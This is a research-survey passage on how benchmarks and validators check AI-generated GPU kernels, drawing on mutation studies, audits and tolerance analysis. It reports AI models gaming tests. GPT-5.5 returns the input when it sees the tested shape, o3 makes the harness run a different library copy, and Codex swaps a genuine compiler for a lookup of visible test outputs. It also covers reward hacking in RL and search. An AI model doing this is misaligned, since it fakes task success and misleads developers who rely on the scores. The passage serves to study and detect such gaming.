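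SOL-ExecBench states more of its requirements explicitly. Its 235 problems cover formats from fp32 to NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each group of 16 numbers shares a scale. Each problem definition includes a PyTorch reference and the format of every input and output, and the harness rejects a kernel whose output has the wrong format. For bf16 and fp32 problems, Lin and colleagues set tolerances by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance those runs required.

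Their rule for the arithmetic inside the kernel is less clear. They list computing in fp16 as an exploit, but they permit a kernel to use lower precision if its input and output formats match and it meets the tight tolerances. This is reasonable when a problem doesn't need 32 bits, but whether the shortcut counts as an exploit then depends on the test inputs and the tolerance. Reading the code instead is hardly practical, since the agents in *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which compete on this benchmark, write kernels with a median length of about 7,000 lines.

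The format for these problem definitions comes from *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from the workloads of running language models. It provides a standard way to specify a kernel's contract and has separate evaluation methods for kernels that use number formats with very few bits. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reuses its tolerance tests. For some kernels with small output values, it scales the tolerance to the output, because a fixed tolerance would accept almost any result.

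Sakana AI's robust-kbench and the system built around it rely on varied test conditions and language-model reviewers. Varied inputs can expose a reduction in precision if some of them overflow fp16, but they don't specify which format the model should use. Language-model review has a similar limit. *KernelBench-Verified* used two models to review 453 fast kernels and check, among other things, whether format conversions preserve "the required numerical precision", but KernelBench's tasks don't state a required precision for the arithmetic.

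The most explicit rules apply to quantization, where lower precision is the purpose of the task. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes six such tasks, most of which use 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. A program first scans the source code, rejecting calls to ready-made quantization functions and looking for code that computes a scale and explicitly converts the numbers. The output must then meet limits on its direction as a vector, its average relative error and its root-mean-square error. The error limits would reject an output with every value doubled, which the direction test alone would accept.

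None of the five systems that Wang and colleagues tested solved any of the six tasks. Ten of the 30 attempts compiled, ran and passed the source scan, but all ten failed the output comparison. The researchers conclude that models don't reliably treat the numerical contract as part of the computation. Ten attempts are too few to show which part of the contract the models got wrong. The systems tested are also not the latest.

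For their other tasks, Wang and colleagues require the output's format to match the reference's exactly before comparing values. This catches a kernel that returns fp16 when the task asks for fp32, but not one that computes in fp16 and converts its result to fp32 at the last step.

Checking a kernel's internal arithmetic requires knowing what the kernel is supposed to do. Shah and Shrestha test a kernel only against the precision it declares. For fp16 inputs, they round the reference's inputs to fp16 once and then run the reference in fp32, which separates the unavoidable input error from errors the kernel adds. All 213 accepted kernels they tested from Sakana AI's collection failed at first, mostly because the kernels support only fp32 by design. Shah and Shrestha left those precision failures out of their reported rate because no one had claimed that the kernels would work in other formats.

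## Code written for the tested inputs only

A kernel that keeps full precision can still pass only because the test inputs share some property. In KernelBench's ReLU task, the input is an array of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, all between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the array has exactly these dimensions and, if it does, returns the input without computing anything. *KernelBench-Verified* reports a 374x speedup for this kernel, the highest in the evaluation.

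A correct kernel could not run nearly that fast. The array holds 1.6 billion numbers, so reading and writing each one once moves 12.9 GB of data, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the NVIDIA H200 chip that ran the test. PyTorch has to move the same data, so a correct kernel has little room to beat PyTorch's time.

For arrays of any other shape, the code runs an ordinary ReLU kernel that works, so a test that tried only new shapes would find no fault. The shape check tests the wrong condition. The shortcut is right when no number is negative, and confirming that would mean reading the whole array. *KernelBench-Verified* calls the shortcut deliberate because the dimensions in the check match the test exactly. The standard prompt gave GPT-5.5 those dimensions, since it includes get_inputs, which sets the shape and the range of the values.

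### New values at the same shape

KernelBench-Verified tested seven models in May 2026, and newer versions have since replaced most of them. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest correct one counted. To be correct, a kernel had to match the reference on the official inputs and on three altered copies of them. One copy multiplies the inputs by 3 to test for overflow, another multiplies them by 0.01 to test for problems near zero, and the third reverses their signs to test code that treats negative numbers differently. With the signs reversed, the ReLU shortcut is off by up to 1.

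On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed on the official inputs but failed on an altered copy of them. Twenty-six of these tasks are in Level 1. Reversing the signs of the inputs exposed the most failures.

The altered inputs also cut GPT-5.5's average Level 1 speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, measured against PyTorch in full fp32. The model still had a passing kernel for 99% of the tasks, because a slower, correct attempt could replace one that used a shortcut. The ReLU kernel alone may explain more than a third of the drop. The average is a geometric mean over about 100 tasks, so changing one speedup from 374 to 1 lowers it by about 6%.

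Some of these failures are not shortcuts. In one task, GPT-5.5 fused several steps that end in a group normalization, which subtracts the mean of a group of values and divides by their spread. The kernel computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which takes only one pass over the data. When these two terms are nearly equal, rounding can remove the difference between them. For the values 10,000 and 10,001, the variance is 0.25, but in fp32 both terms round to 100,010,000 and their difference is 0.

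On the official inputs, this kernel's error was below 0.0001. It rose to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large and to 0.089 when they were a hundredth of the size. The paper attributes the error to the variance formula, but larger numbers alone don't make the formula less accurate, because tripling every value makes both of its terms nine times as large. For the formula to cause the error, the earlier steps, an activation function and an added bias, would have to bring the values closer together relative to their size.

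### Kernels that passed the new values too

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reviewed 453 fast kernels and both flagged the same six, all of which had passed all four sets of inputs. One was the hinge-loss kernel that looks up its targets by row instead of by column. The paper classifies it as an exploit, but an ordinary indexing mistake explains it at least as well.

Another flagged kernel, written by GPT-5.5, computes running products along each row of a 32,768 by 32,768 array, so each output is the product of all the numbers up to that position. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product soon becomes too small for fp32 and rounds to zero. The kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops working on a row once the product reaches zero, usually within the first 150 numbers. It ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

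This kernel stops early only once the product reaches zero, and any finite factor after that leaves it at zero. Apart from the sign of some zeros, the output is therefore wrong only if a NaN or an infinity comes later in the row. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was mistaken when it judged the kernel wrong for inputs of 1 or more, and the paper is mistaken to accept a similar argument. The kernel's speed, however, does depend on the test inputs. One thread handles each row, so if the numbers were close to 1, it would have to work through all 32,768 of them, and the speedup would probably disappear. The altered inputs can't reveal this because the benchmark times kernels only on the official ones.

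Gemini 3 Flash wrote a kernel for NetVLAD, a network layer that summarizes features as 32 vectors, one per cluster. The reference code scales each vector to length 1, joins them into one long vector and divides that by its length. The kernel always divides by √32 instead of computing the length, which is correct only if all 32 vectors have length 1. But a cluster with no features has a vector of zeros. With one such cluster, the correct divisor is √31, so the kernel's outputs are 1.6% too small.

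Even an input with an empty cluster would probably not expose this fault. The joined vector has 16,384 elements and a Euclidean norm of 1, so a typical element is about 0.008. A 1.6% error in such an element is about 0.0001, a tenth of the benchmark's tolerance.

The developers conclude that four of the six flagged kernels are real exploits, but they don't count other faulty code. Claude alone flagged eight more, which the paper describes as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions that happen to stay within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for mishandling NaN and other edge cases.

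Reading the code works better when the cheating is blatant. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied agents on ordinary programming problems where the agents could easily hard-code the test cases. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and held-out tests added little. A wrong array index or a constant that is nearly always right is much easier to miss than a table of memorized answers.

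For the four tasks with confirmed exploits, KernelBench-Verified removed the input generator and the exact dimensions from the prompt and had the models try again. The new kernels did not contain the faults. Four tasks are too few to show that this works in general, and a new attempt with the original prompt might also have avoided some of the mistakes.

### Shortcuts that are valid

Some kernels correctly skip work that the reference does but the answer doesn't require. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 64x speedup in the diagonal-matrix task from scaling rows, a method that is correct for any finite input. In another KernelBench task, the reference averages an image down to a single value and then averages that value again. The second average changes nothing, so a kernel can leave it out.

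Three Level 2 tasks have an official output that is always zero. GPT-5.5's 235x speedup comes from one of them, which replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero. Returning zeros is correct there, but the speedup doesn't measure skill at writing kernels.

In a second zero task, the output is guaranteed to be zero only while the network is untrained. The task applies a group normalization and averages the result. The normalization subtracts each group's mean, which alone would make the average zero, but PyTorch's group normalization ordinarily also multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. These start at 1 and 0, and training changes them. *KernelBench-Verified* nevertheless states that the average is zero for any input and any weights. GPT-5.5's kernel gets a 71x speedup by always returning 0, but if every shift became 0.5 and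 the scales stayed at 1, the correct output would be 0.5.

Flawed tasks can account for much of an average speedup. According to Veit, the speedup Sakana AI measured with robust-kbench fell from 3.13 to 1.49 after tasks the company considered contaminated were removed.

| Task | What the kernel does | Speedup | When its output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal matrix product | Scales rows instead of multiplying matrices | 64x | Never, for finite inputs |
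| Two opposite cut-offs at zero | Returns zeros | 235x | Never, for finite inputs |
| Average after group normalization | Returns zeros | 71x | After training changes the scale or shift |
| Running product | Stops when the product reaches zero | 4.3x | If a NaN or infinity follows |
| NetVLAD | Divides by a constant | 1.1x | If a cluster is empty |
| ReLU | Returns the input at the tested shape | 374x | If any input is negative |

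### Should a kernel work at other shapes?

Two of the six flagged kernels hard-code a dimension. One of them fuses several operations over 64 channels, and its main loop has a fixed limit of 64. Because this limit is set before compilation, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the chip's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. It still gives the right answer with fewer channels, because the loop stops early, but it skips any channels beyond 64 without reporting an error.

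The other is part of a vision transformer, a network that processes images with attention. GPT-5.5 wrote the network's sums to cover exactly 128 terms, the size the task sets. The reference's default is 512, so with default settings each sum would leave out three quarters of its terms.

*KernelBench-Verified* counts both kernels as legitimate. The paper argues that a fast kernel must be written for dimensions known in advance, because they determine how many threads to start, how much shared memory to reserve and how many numbers to load at once. Testing such a kernel at other shapes would measure its flexibility and penalize the technique that makes hand-written kernels faster than general library code.

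Shah and Shrestha take the opposite view in their audit. They treat each accepted kernel as a replacement for a PyTorch module, so it should work wherever the module does. By this standard, 420 accepted kernels failed at a new shape (18.1% of those where the test applied), as did 37 of the 213 kernels from Sakana AI's collection. Veit adds that kernels tuned for particular shapes rarely come with a statement that they work only for those shapes.

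The 18.1% includes kernels that reject a new shape as well as kernels that return wrong numbers. At least 40 of the 420 rejected the shape, which an engineer would notice immediately and Veit's contracts explicitly allow. The result also depends on which shapes the reference accepts. The same test flagged one of Shah and Shrestha's own kernels for not checking that two channel counts matched. When they added the check to both the kernel and its reference, the verdict changed from a failure to "not applicable".

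Speed justifies fixing a dimension in the code, but not leaving out a check. Comparing a few dimensions before a kernel starts takes almost no time, and if they don't match, the program can report an error or switch to a slower general version. GPT-5.5's ReLU code handles other shapes this way, but the two kernels that the benchmark calls legitimate don't.

### Optimizing larger programs

The same problem affects ordinary software. GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which AI agents try to speed up real code libraries. An agent succeeds if its change passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup.

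In one task, an agent had to speed up the selection of rows from a dataset. If the requested row numbers are consecutive, the program can copy one block, which is about 100 times as fast as fetching the rows one by one. The expert's version checks every number, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's version checks only the first, middle and last. For rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, all three checks pass, and the program returns rows 0 to 4 instead. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, which almost never contain such a pattern.

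GSO uses a detector, tuned on hundreds of hand-checked cases, to find changes like this. For each change, it gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's solution, the agent's solution and a set of criteria, then takes the majority of several GPT-5 verdicts. On average, the detector flagged 30% of a model's attempts. Flagged attempts that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, and those that also met the 95% speed requirement made up 1% to 5%.

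These figures cover models from 2025 and include more than wrong answers. In one flagged case, OpenAI's o3 attacked the harness by making the benchmark run a different copy of the library. In another, GPT-5 stored the exponential of all 65,536 possible fp16 values in a table. The table gives the right result for every fp16 input, so the developers objected instead to the speedup's narrow scope and to bypassing the library's normal code. This case is closer to hard-coding a kernel's shape than to the faulty row check.

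### Why search favours skipped work

Choosing the fastest kernel tends to favor shortcuts, because they save time. Suppose that 1% of the kernels a model writes contain a shortcut that passes the test and beats every correct kernel. If the model writes one kernel, the chance of accepting a shortcut is 1%. If it writes five and the system keeps the fastest, the chance is 5%. With 128 kernels it is 72%, although the share of kernels containing a shortcut is still 1%. An ordinary bug has no particular effect on speed, so if it occurred equally often, its chance of being in the fastest kernel would stay at about 1%.

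*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that discarded real work in this way. Coding agents had to write a C compiler and could see 46 tests, while 299 hidden tests checked how the same language features worked together. OpenAI's Codex first wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results and wrote a program that looked them up. The search kept this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

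An earlier study by the same group, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), followed searches of up to 100 steps on 43 KernelBench tasks. The agents saw each kernel's speedup when it ran alone. The researchers also installed the kernels in complete networks and measured how fast those trained. Reward hacking is a gain in the score without a gain in what the score should measure. The study counted a result as reward hacking if a kernel ran faster alone but training failed or did not speed up. This happened in 73.8% of cases. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

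A kernel can count toward the 73.8% without giving wrong answers. If an activation function takes 2% of the training time, a kernel that doubles its speed saves only 1%, which timing noise can easily hide. A kernel may also fail in training because it has no code for computing gradients, which the original task never required. The gap could also widen without more wrong answers, since a longer search finds more kernels that are faster alone but too minor to affect training.

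The study's second set of tasks gives cleaner evidence of code fitted to the tests. It consisted of ten programming-contest problems, and the agents saw scores on only some of the test cases. 46.8% of the time, the visible score improved but the score on all the test cases didn't.

The researchers also had the agents review their own search for signs of cheating. With a 15% chance of review after each step, the rate on kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but at 10% and 20% it stayed around 80%. A real effect would be unlikely to appear only at 15%, so much of the difference is probably noise.

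Choosing agents by their scores on hidden data may work better. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system repeatedly rewrite an optimization agent's code, and kept a new version only if its solutions scored better on data the agent never saw. None of the tasks used for this selection involved kernels, but the agent's hacking rate on kernel tasks, measured much as in the earlier study, still fell from 55% to 32%. An agent that engineers developed by hand had a rate of 39%.

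The test had only 38 cases, so the fall is from 21 cases to 12, and the hand-built agent is three cases behind. The final agent also adds to every code-writing prompt a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. That reminder might account for some of the improvement, but the researchers did not test the changes separately.

### When speed is the training reward

A search that keeps a shortcut affects one program, but reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce shortcuts on other tasks as well. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 KernelBench tasks. A kernel that failed the correctness test scored 0. One that passed scored

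0.3 + (PyTorch's running time / the kernel's running time)

A correct kernel as fast as PyTorch therefore scores 1.3, while one as fast as the ReLU shortcut would score 374.3. In the simpler of the two training methods that Baronio and colleagues tried, the model writes 16 kernels for a task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 15 correct kernels score 1.3 and the shortcut scores 374.3, the shortcut gets about +3.9 and each correct kernel about −0.26, so training makes the shortcut more likely and all 15 correct kernels less likely.

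Baronio and colleagues found reward hacking "prevalent" during training. Their main example is a model that copies the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel, which gives the right output but avoids the task. They responded with strict rules, including one that requires the computation to be written entirely in CUDA. Such rules stop copying, but they might not stop the ReLU shortcut, because it includes a real CUDA kernel for other shapes.

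The trained model also benefits from a large search when Baronio and colleagues evaluate it. For each task, it makes 16 separate attempts with eight rounds of revision each, producing 128 kernels, and the fastest one that passes determines the best score.

CUDA-L1 can also spread a shortcut through its prompts. It stores every successful kernel in a database and puts two of them, with their speeds, into each new prompt, favouring fast ones. The model has to explain why the faster one is better and improve on it. A shortcut that passes the test can enter the database and become an example for the model to follow.

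Li and colleagues test each kernel on 1,000 random inputs, which would not expose the ReLU shortcut if every number lay between 0 and 1. They also list forbidden tricks in their prompts and have a second model, aided by a database of known exploits, inspect kernels whose reward suddenly jumps. Finally, they smooth and cap the rewards. The cap limits how much one extreme result can influence training, but a shortcut at the cap still gets a higher reward than any correct kernel below it. The inspection would probably catch a 374x speedup, but it would miss a shortcut like the one in NetVLAD, which gained only 10%, because the reward would not jump.

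## How often accepted kernels turn out to be wrong

Individual faulty kernels show only that a test can miss a fault, so researchers have measured how often this happens in two ways. Some plant faults in correct kernels and count how many still pass the test. This gives the test's miss rate, the share of faulty kernels it accepts. Others take kernels that an ordinary test has accepted and check them more strictly, which gives the share of accepted kernels that are faulty.

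These two numbers can be far apart. Suppose that a fraction w of the kernels a model writes are faulty, and that the test misses a fraction m of those but accepts every correct kernel. The faulty share of accepted kernels is then

wm / (wm + 1 − w)

If a test suite misses 17% of faulty kernels, about 2% of the kernels it accepts are wrong when one in ten generated kernels is faulty, and about 15% are wrong when half are faulty. To estimate how many accepted kernels are wrong, an engineer therefore needs to know both the miss rate and how often the model makes mistakes.

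### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation analysis, which dates from the 1970s, measures a test's strength by how many altered copies (mutants) of a correct program it detects. In September 2026, Du and colleagues used this method to measure KernelBench's check.

Du and colleagues couldn't plant faults in the PyTorch references, because those rely on closed libraries. Instead, they had a language model write a plain CUDA kernel for each of 188 tasks in Levels 1 and 2, and kept only kernels that matched the official reference. They then applied 124 rewriting rules, which make changes such as turning a plus into a minus, deleting a barrier, or making a loop stop one step early. Each place in the code where a rule fits produces one mutant. Compiling a mutant the usual way takes about 200 seconds, so they used a compiler that takes 0.084 seconds.

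| Stage | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Generated | 10,303 |
| Did not compile | 1,594 |
| Duplicated another mutant or the original | 456 |
| Distinct | 8,253 |
| Distinct and with a witness | 7,384 |
| Detected by the official check | 6,136 |
| Missed by the official check | 1,248 |

The official check here uses five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01. It missed 16.9% of the mutants that had a witness.

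### Why a mutant needs a witness

Some mutants are not faulty. For example, if a rule consistently changes which group of threads handles which part of an array, the output stays the same. Other mutants contain real faults that never affect the output, such as a write past the end of an array into unused memory. Comparing outputs cannot detect either kind, so counting them as misses would lower every test's score without showing which test is better.

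Du and colleagues therefore count a mutant only if they found a witness, a valid input on which the mutant fails the comparison while the correct kernel passes. To find witnesses, they tried many inputs besides the official ones, including some that a language model designed to expose particular kinds of fault.

The search found no witness for 869 distinct mutants. The miss rate is 16.9% if all of these are harmless and 25.7% if all of them are faulty. Both figures leave out small errors, because a witness has to push the output outside the 0.01 tolerance. A tighter tolerance would result in more faults and more misses.

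### Which faults get through

| Kind of fault | Example | Mutants with a witness | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus becomes a minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes change places | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | A maximum becomes a minimum | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | A bounds check disappears | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | A barrier disappears | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | The kernel stores a result in fp16 | 271 | 78.6% |

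(The six groups add up to 22 fewer mutants than the total, which the paper doesn't explain.)

Arithmetic faults usually change most of the output, so almost any input exposes them. Exposing other kinds of fault more often requires particular input shapes, particular timing or a tight tolerance.

The overall miss rate depends heavily on the mix of faults. Arithmetic mutants make up almost half of the total and lower the average. If each of the six kinds counted equally, the miss rate would be 28%. Nobody knows which mix is closer to the mistakes that language models make. The precision figure also depends largely on one rule, which stores a result in fp16 and accounts for 169 of the 213 misses. Without that rule, the check misses about half of the precision faults.

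The check's miss rate varies as much across tasks as across faults. On half of the tasks it misses less than 10% of the faults, but on some transposed convolutions and reductions it misses 40% to 73%. A pass on one of those tasks is much weaker evidence that a kernel is correct than a pass on a typical task.

### Faults in whole networks

Du and colleagues repeated the experiment on 48 of the 50 complete networks in Level 3. The check missed 17.3% of the 8,519 mutants with a witness, which is hardly different from the 16.9% in the original experiment. They nevertheless conclude that checking is weaker for whole networks "on every accounting".

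Their better evidence is that 43.0% of all distinct mutants of networks pass, whether or not they have a witness, compared with 25.7% for single operations and short sequences. However, they searched much less thoroughly for witnesses in the networks, which left 3,842 mutants unresolved, some of which may be harmless.

The type of network seems to matter more than its depth. In VGG-19, an image network that stacks similar layers without normalization, 90% of the mutants passed. In ResNet-18, which normalizes repeatedly, only 11% did, even though its implementation chains 51 kernels. This is probably because signals in an untrained network without normalization shrink from layer to layer, so an early fault barely changes the output. The median network had a rate of 25.7%, the same as the simpler tasks, so the higher average comes from a minority of networks like VGG-19.

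### What planted faults can show

A second study, *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found a similar miss rate with different kernels. The researchers planted 1,646 faults in 90 fast kernels that an earlier test had accepted. Many of the altered kernels were unusable, often because the unmodified kernel failed. The researchers could show that 616 of the rest were faulty, and 77 of those (12.5%) had passed a test on five random inputs at a tolerance of 0.01.

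Another 450 mutants passed, and the study found no witness for them. If all of them were faulty, the miss rate would be 49% instead of 12.5%. The study looks for witnesses by comparing each mutant with the unmodified kernel rather than the PyTorch reference, so its rate doesn't measure quite the same thing as the 16.9%.

Faults that researchers choose by hand are less informative because they may be too easy to catch. *KernelMutate* reruns ten of Sarkar's faulty kernels with eleven test strategies. All eleven, including an adapted version of the ordinary five-input check at a tolerance of 0.01, caught all ten faults. This result casts further doubt on Sarkar's report that a standard check accepted such kernels. It also means the ten faults can't show which strategy is best.

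According to Du and colleagues, their number proves that the official check misses certain faults, and it allows a fair comparison between tests. It doesn't show that any accepted kernel is correct, or how many are wrong. Their mutants come from simple kernels, so the study doesn't cover faults specific to tensor cores or to complex schemes for moving data.

One small test checked whether the planted faults are realistic. A language model wrote optimized kernels for 60 tasks, and three of the kernels failed. One didn't compile, one crashed because it loaded several numbers at once from a misaligned address without checking the alignment first, and one returned wrong values. The crash and the wrong values resemble the planted faults. But three cases are very few, and the comparison with the reference had caught all of them.

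### Twelve checks on accepted kernels

To measure how many accepted kernels are wrong, Shah and Shrestha took 2,638 from a public dataset released with Dr. Kernel, a system that trains models to write Triton kernels. The dataset doesn't record whether a kernel passed its correctness test, so they counted a kernel as accepted if the dataset lists a positive speedup for it. This criterion is somewhat loose, since their copy of KernelBench's check, at a tolerance of 0.01, rejects 166 of the 2,638.

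They turned Veit's twelve classes of kernel contract into twelve automatic checks:

| What a kernel must do | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels to which the check applied |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on NaNs and infinities as the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
| Return correct values on varied and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Work at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep an fp32 running total when inputs are fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
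| Keep the error of a sum within a rounding limit | 351 | 13.7% |
| Work in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treat extremely small numbers as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Add correctly on an input that punishes a bad order | 136 | 5.3% |
| Return identical bytes in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Leave the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Compute correct gradients | not applicable | not applicable |
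| Stay within the chip's limits on registers and memory | not applicable | not applicable |

The last two checks could not run, because the dataset contains no gradient code and no record of hardware use.

For sums, the error limit is roughly 4ε√N times the scale of the values, where N is the number of terms and ε is the machine epsilon (0.00000012 in fp32). With 4,096 terms, the limit is about 0.00003 times that scale, which is far tighter than KernelBench's tolerance and too tight for TF32 to meet. But TF32 doesn't explain the overall result, because leaving out every kernel classed as a matrix multiplication hardly changes it.

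In all, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check, and 39.5% failed in a way that doesn't depend on any tolerance. The verifier rejected 1,487 kernels that the copy of KernelBench's check accepted, and accepted only 14 that the copy rejected.

A test that only adds requirements would never accept a kernel that the looser test rejects, so it would produce this one-sided pattern of disagreement. Shah and Shrestha argue instead that a merely stricter test would disagree with the looser one in both directions. The count of 1,487 against 14 shows that the twelve checks are stricter than KernelBench's test, but not whether the added requirements are reasonable.

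### What makes up the 39.5%

The 39.5% figure represents 1,043 kernels. Of these, 868 return an ordinary number where PyTorch returns NaN or infinity, or get the sign of an infinity wrong. Without the check for these errors, 229 kernels (8.7%) remain, and the broader figure falls from 62.1% to 42.9%.

The 39.5% figure therefore depends mostly on whether a kernel that replaces a PyTorch module has to propagate NaNs, as Shah and Shrestha say it does. It doesn't mean that 39.5% of the kernels give wrong answers on ordinary data.

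The 8.7% figure is not the true error rate. It includes 126 kernels whose output changes from run to run, perhaps only in the last digits, and 62 that failed to run, some of them probably because of differences in software versions. It leaves out most kernels that return a wrong finite number, because judging those requires choosing a tolerance.

Some faults in the remaining group are clearly serious. One matrix-multiplication kernel returns the same block of memory on every call, so each call overwrites the previous result. The dataset lists a speedup of 4.04 for this kernel, and Shah and Shrestha attribute the speedup to the reused memory.

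They also report that 54.7% of the kernels fail even without the checks whose results could be disputed over tolerance. But that figure still includes the check on varied and extreme inputs, which has its own tolerance of about 0.00004, so the result is not independent of tolerance.

### The case that the checks are fair

Shah and Shrestha offer four defences against the charge that their verifier is simply too strict.

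The researchers ran the checks on seven of their own kernels, and all seven passed every check that applied. This shows that a kernel can meet the requirements, including the one about NaNs. It is only weak evidence that the checks are fair, because the researchers had used six of the seven kernels to set the tolerances, and the test of other shapes applied to only one kernel.

To test whether the tolerances were sensible, the researchers distorted the output of correct operations by known amounts and noted when each check began to fail. On varied inputs, the limit was 0.00004, while a correct kernel's error was about 0.0000003 and a faulty kernel's was 0.0024. Most of the other limits were also well above the error of a correct kernel and well below that of a faulty one. The exception was the check that used a deliberately bad order of addition, where a real error was only 1.2 times the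 limit.

They also compared their copy of KernelBench's check with the benchmark's actual code on 1,030 of the kernels, and the two agreed 98.5% of the time. Both rejected 171 kernels, which is more than the 166 that the copy rejects in the whole dataset at a tolerance of 0.01, so the comparison probably used the later tolerance of 0.0001. The high agreement suggests that the copy is faithful, but perhaps not at the tolerance behind the 1,487 disagreements.

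Finally, they examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 plainly broken, 8 wrong only under a tight enough tolerance, and 7 outside the scope of the audit. The audit's later filters removed just one of the 31, so most of those seven apparently still count among the 1,487, although they don't belong there. The sample was chosen to cover every type of failure, so its proportions don't carry over to the whole set.

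A rerun of 300 kernels with an older version of PyTorch gave an even higher violation rate, 68.6%, so the result is not specific to one version. These results don't show whether the kernels were required to handle NaNs correctly, because that depends on the contract and the dataset has no written one.

### A weaker result on Sakana AI's kernels

Excluding precision failures, 43 of 213 accepted CUDA kernels from Sakana AI's archive (20.2%) failed at least one check, and some failed more than one. Of the 43, 37 failed at a new shape, 9 mishandled extremely small numbers, and 4 gave varying output. Only one returned wrong values on varied inputs, and none appears to have failed the NaN check, the most common failure in the Triton dataset.

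The sample may not represent the archive well. Shah and Shrestha took the first 214 suitable entries, one of which timed out. The archive holds several kernels for many tasks, so if its entries are grouped by task, the sample covers only a few operations.

### KernelMutate's results on accepted kernels

*KernelMutate* also tests 838 existing CUDA kernels: 526 from KernelBench's published samples, 227 from Sakana AI's archive and 85 from CUDA-L1. On five random inputs at an fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, 548 kernels passed, 177 failed and 113 had no clear result. Li and colleagues then tried inputs with large, tiny, negative or mostly zero values, as well as fp16 and bf16 inputs.

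| Result for the 548 accepted kernels | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on an fp32 input | 136 | 24.8% |
| Failed only in fp16 or bf16 | 362 | 66.1% |
| Failed only under other testing tools | 12 | 2.2% |
| No failure found | 38 | 6.9% |

Almost all of the low-precision failures are harmless to a careful user. In 359 of the 362 cases, the kernel either won't run or stops with an error, and its publisher had not clearly promised support for those formats. Adding these cases to the fp32 failures would suggest that over 90% of accepted kernels are defective, a conclusion Li and colleagues explicitly reject.

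The 136 fp32 failures are more serious, but some may be false alarms. The full set of tests also flagged 7 of 16 kernels that Sarkar had labelled correct, all on values close to overflow. A milder set, with eight distributions of values, flagged none of the 16 but still failed 113 of the accepted kernels, or 21%. Sixteen correct kernels are a small sample, but 21% is probably the safer estimate.

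Custom code can also fail a test even though its output is correct. One ReLU program from CUDA-L1 returns the right output but overwrites negative numbers in its input array. The official inputs contain no negative numbers, so they never trigger this.

A program can pass its tests even when its custom kernel is wrong. One published MobileNet program passed 24 tests, but it uses PyTorch for everything and never calls the custom kernel it contains. When the researchers called the kernel directly, it returned an array with three dimensions instead of four.

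The failure rate in the study was much lower under milder conditions. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the same 838 programs with a tolerance of 0.01 and up to 48 inputs, most of them from the original generators. In fp32, 30 of the 665 programs that gave a clear result failed (4.5%).

Testing the 548 accepted kernels on 32 extra inputs from the original generator exposed only three failures. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that running a hundred trials instead of five made no difference, but this doesn't hold for every kind of program. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports an audit of the top five entries in a competition for fast QR factorization, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones. All five had passed every accuracy test in the competition. The audit ran 1,050 cases from the competition's own generator and found that passing those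 tests did not guarantee the same accuracy on new inputs.

### Auditing the validators

In *KernelAudit*, the same group (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of six validators, the programs that accept or reject kernels, with those of a separate audit. The audit requires correct output, honest timing and, for most tasks, a kernel that does the main computation itself instead of leaving it to a library.

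To detect library use, the audit replaces the result of a suspicious library call with random noise. If the final output changes, the program depends on that call. A second method compares the names of the kernels that run on the GPU with a list of 23,666 names from NVIDIA's libraries.

The audit covered 716 cases, passed 172, failed 397 and left 147 undecided. These are the results for kernels from CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI that each validator had accepted and the audit could decide:

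| Validator | Tolerance in fp32 | Failed the audit | Wrong output | Forbidden library use | Human reviewers' estimate of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | 56.1% | 8.4% | 51.9% | 44.2% |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 69.8% | 4.1% | 67.4% | 49.7% |
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 70.8% | 9.1% | 66.6% | 51.6% |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 69.7% | 4.0% | 67.5% | 46.1% |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 64.8% | 10.1% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
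| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 59.3% | 8.7% | 55.0% | 50.6% |

(A kernel can count under both wrong output and forbidden library use.)

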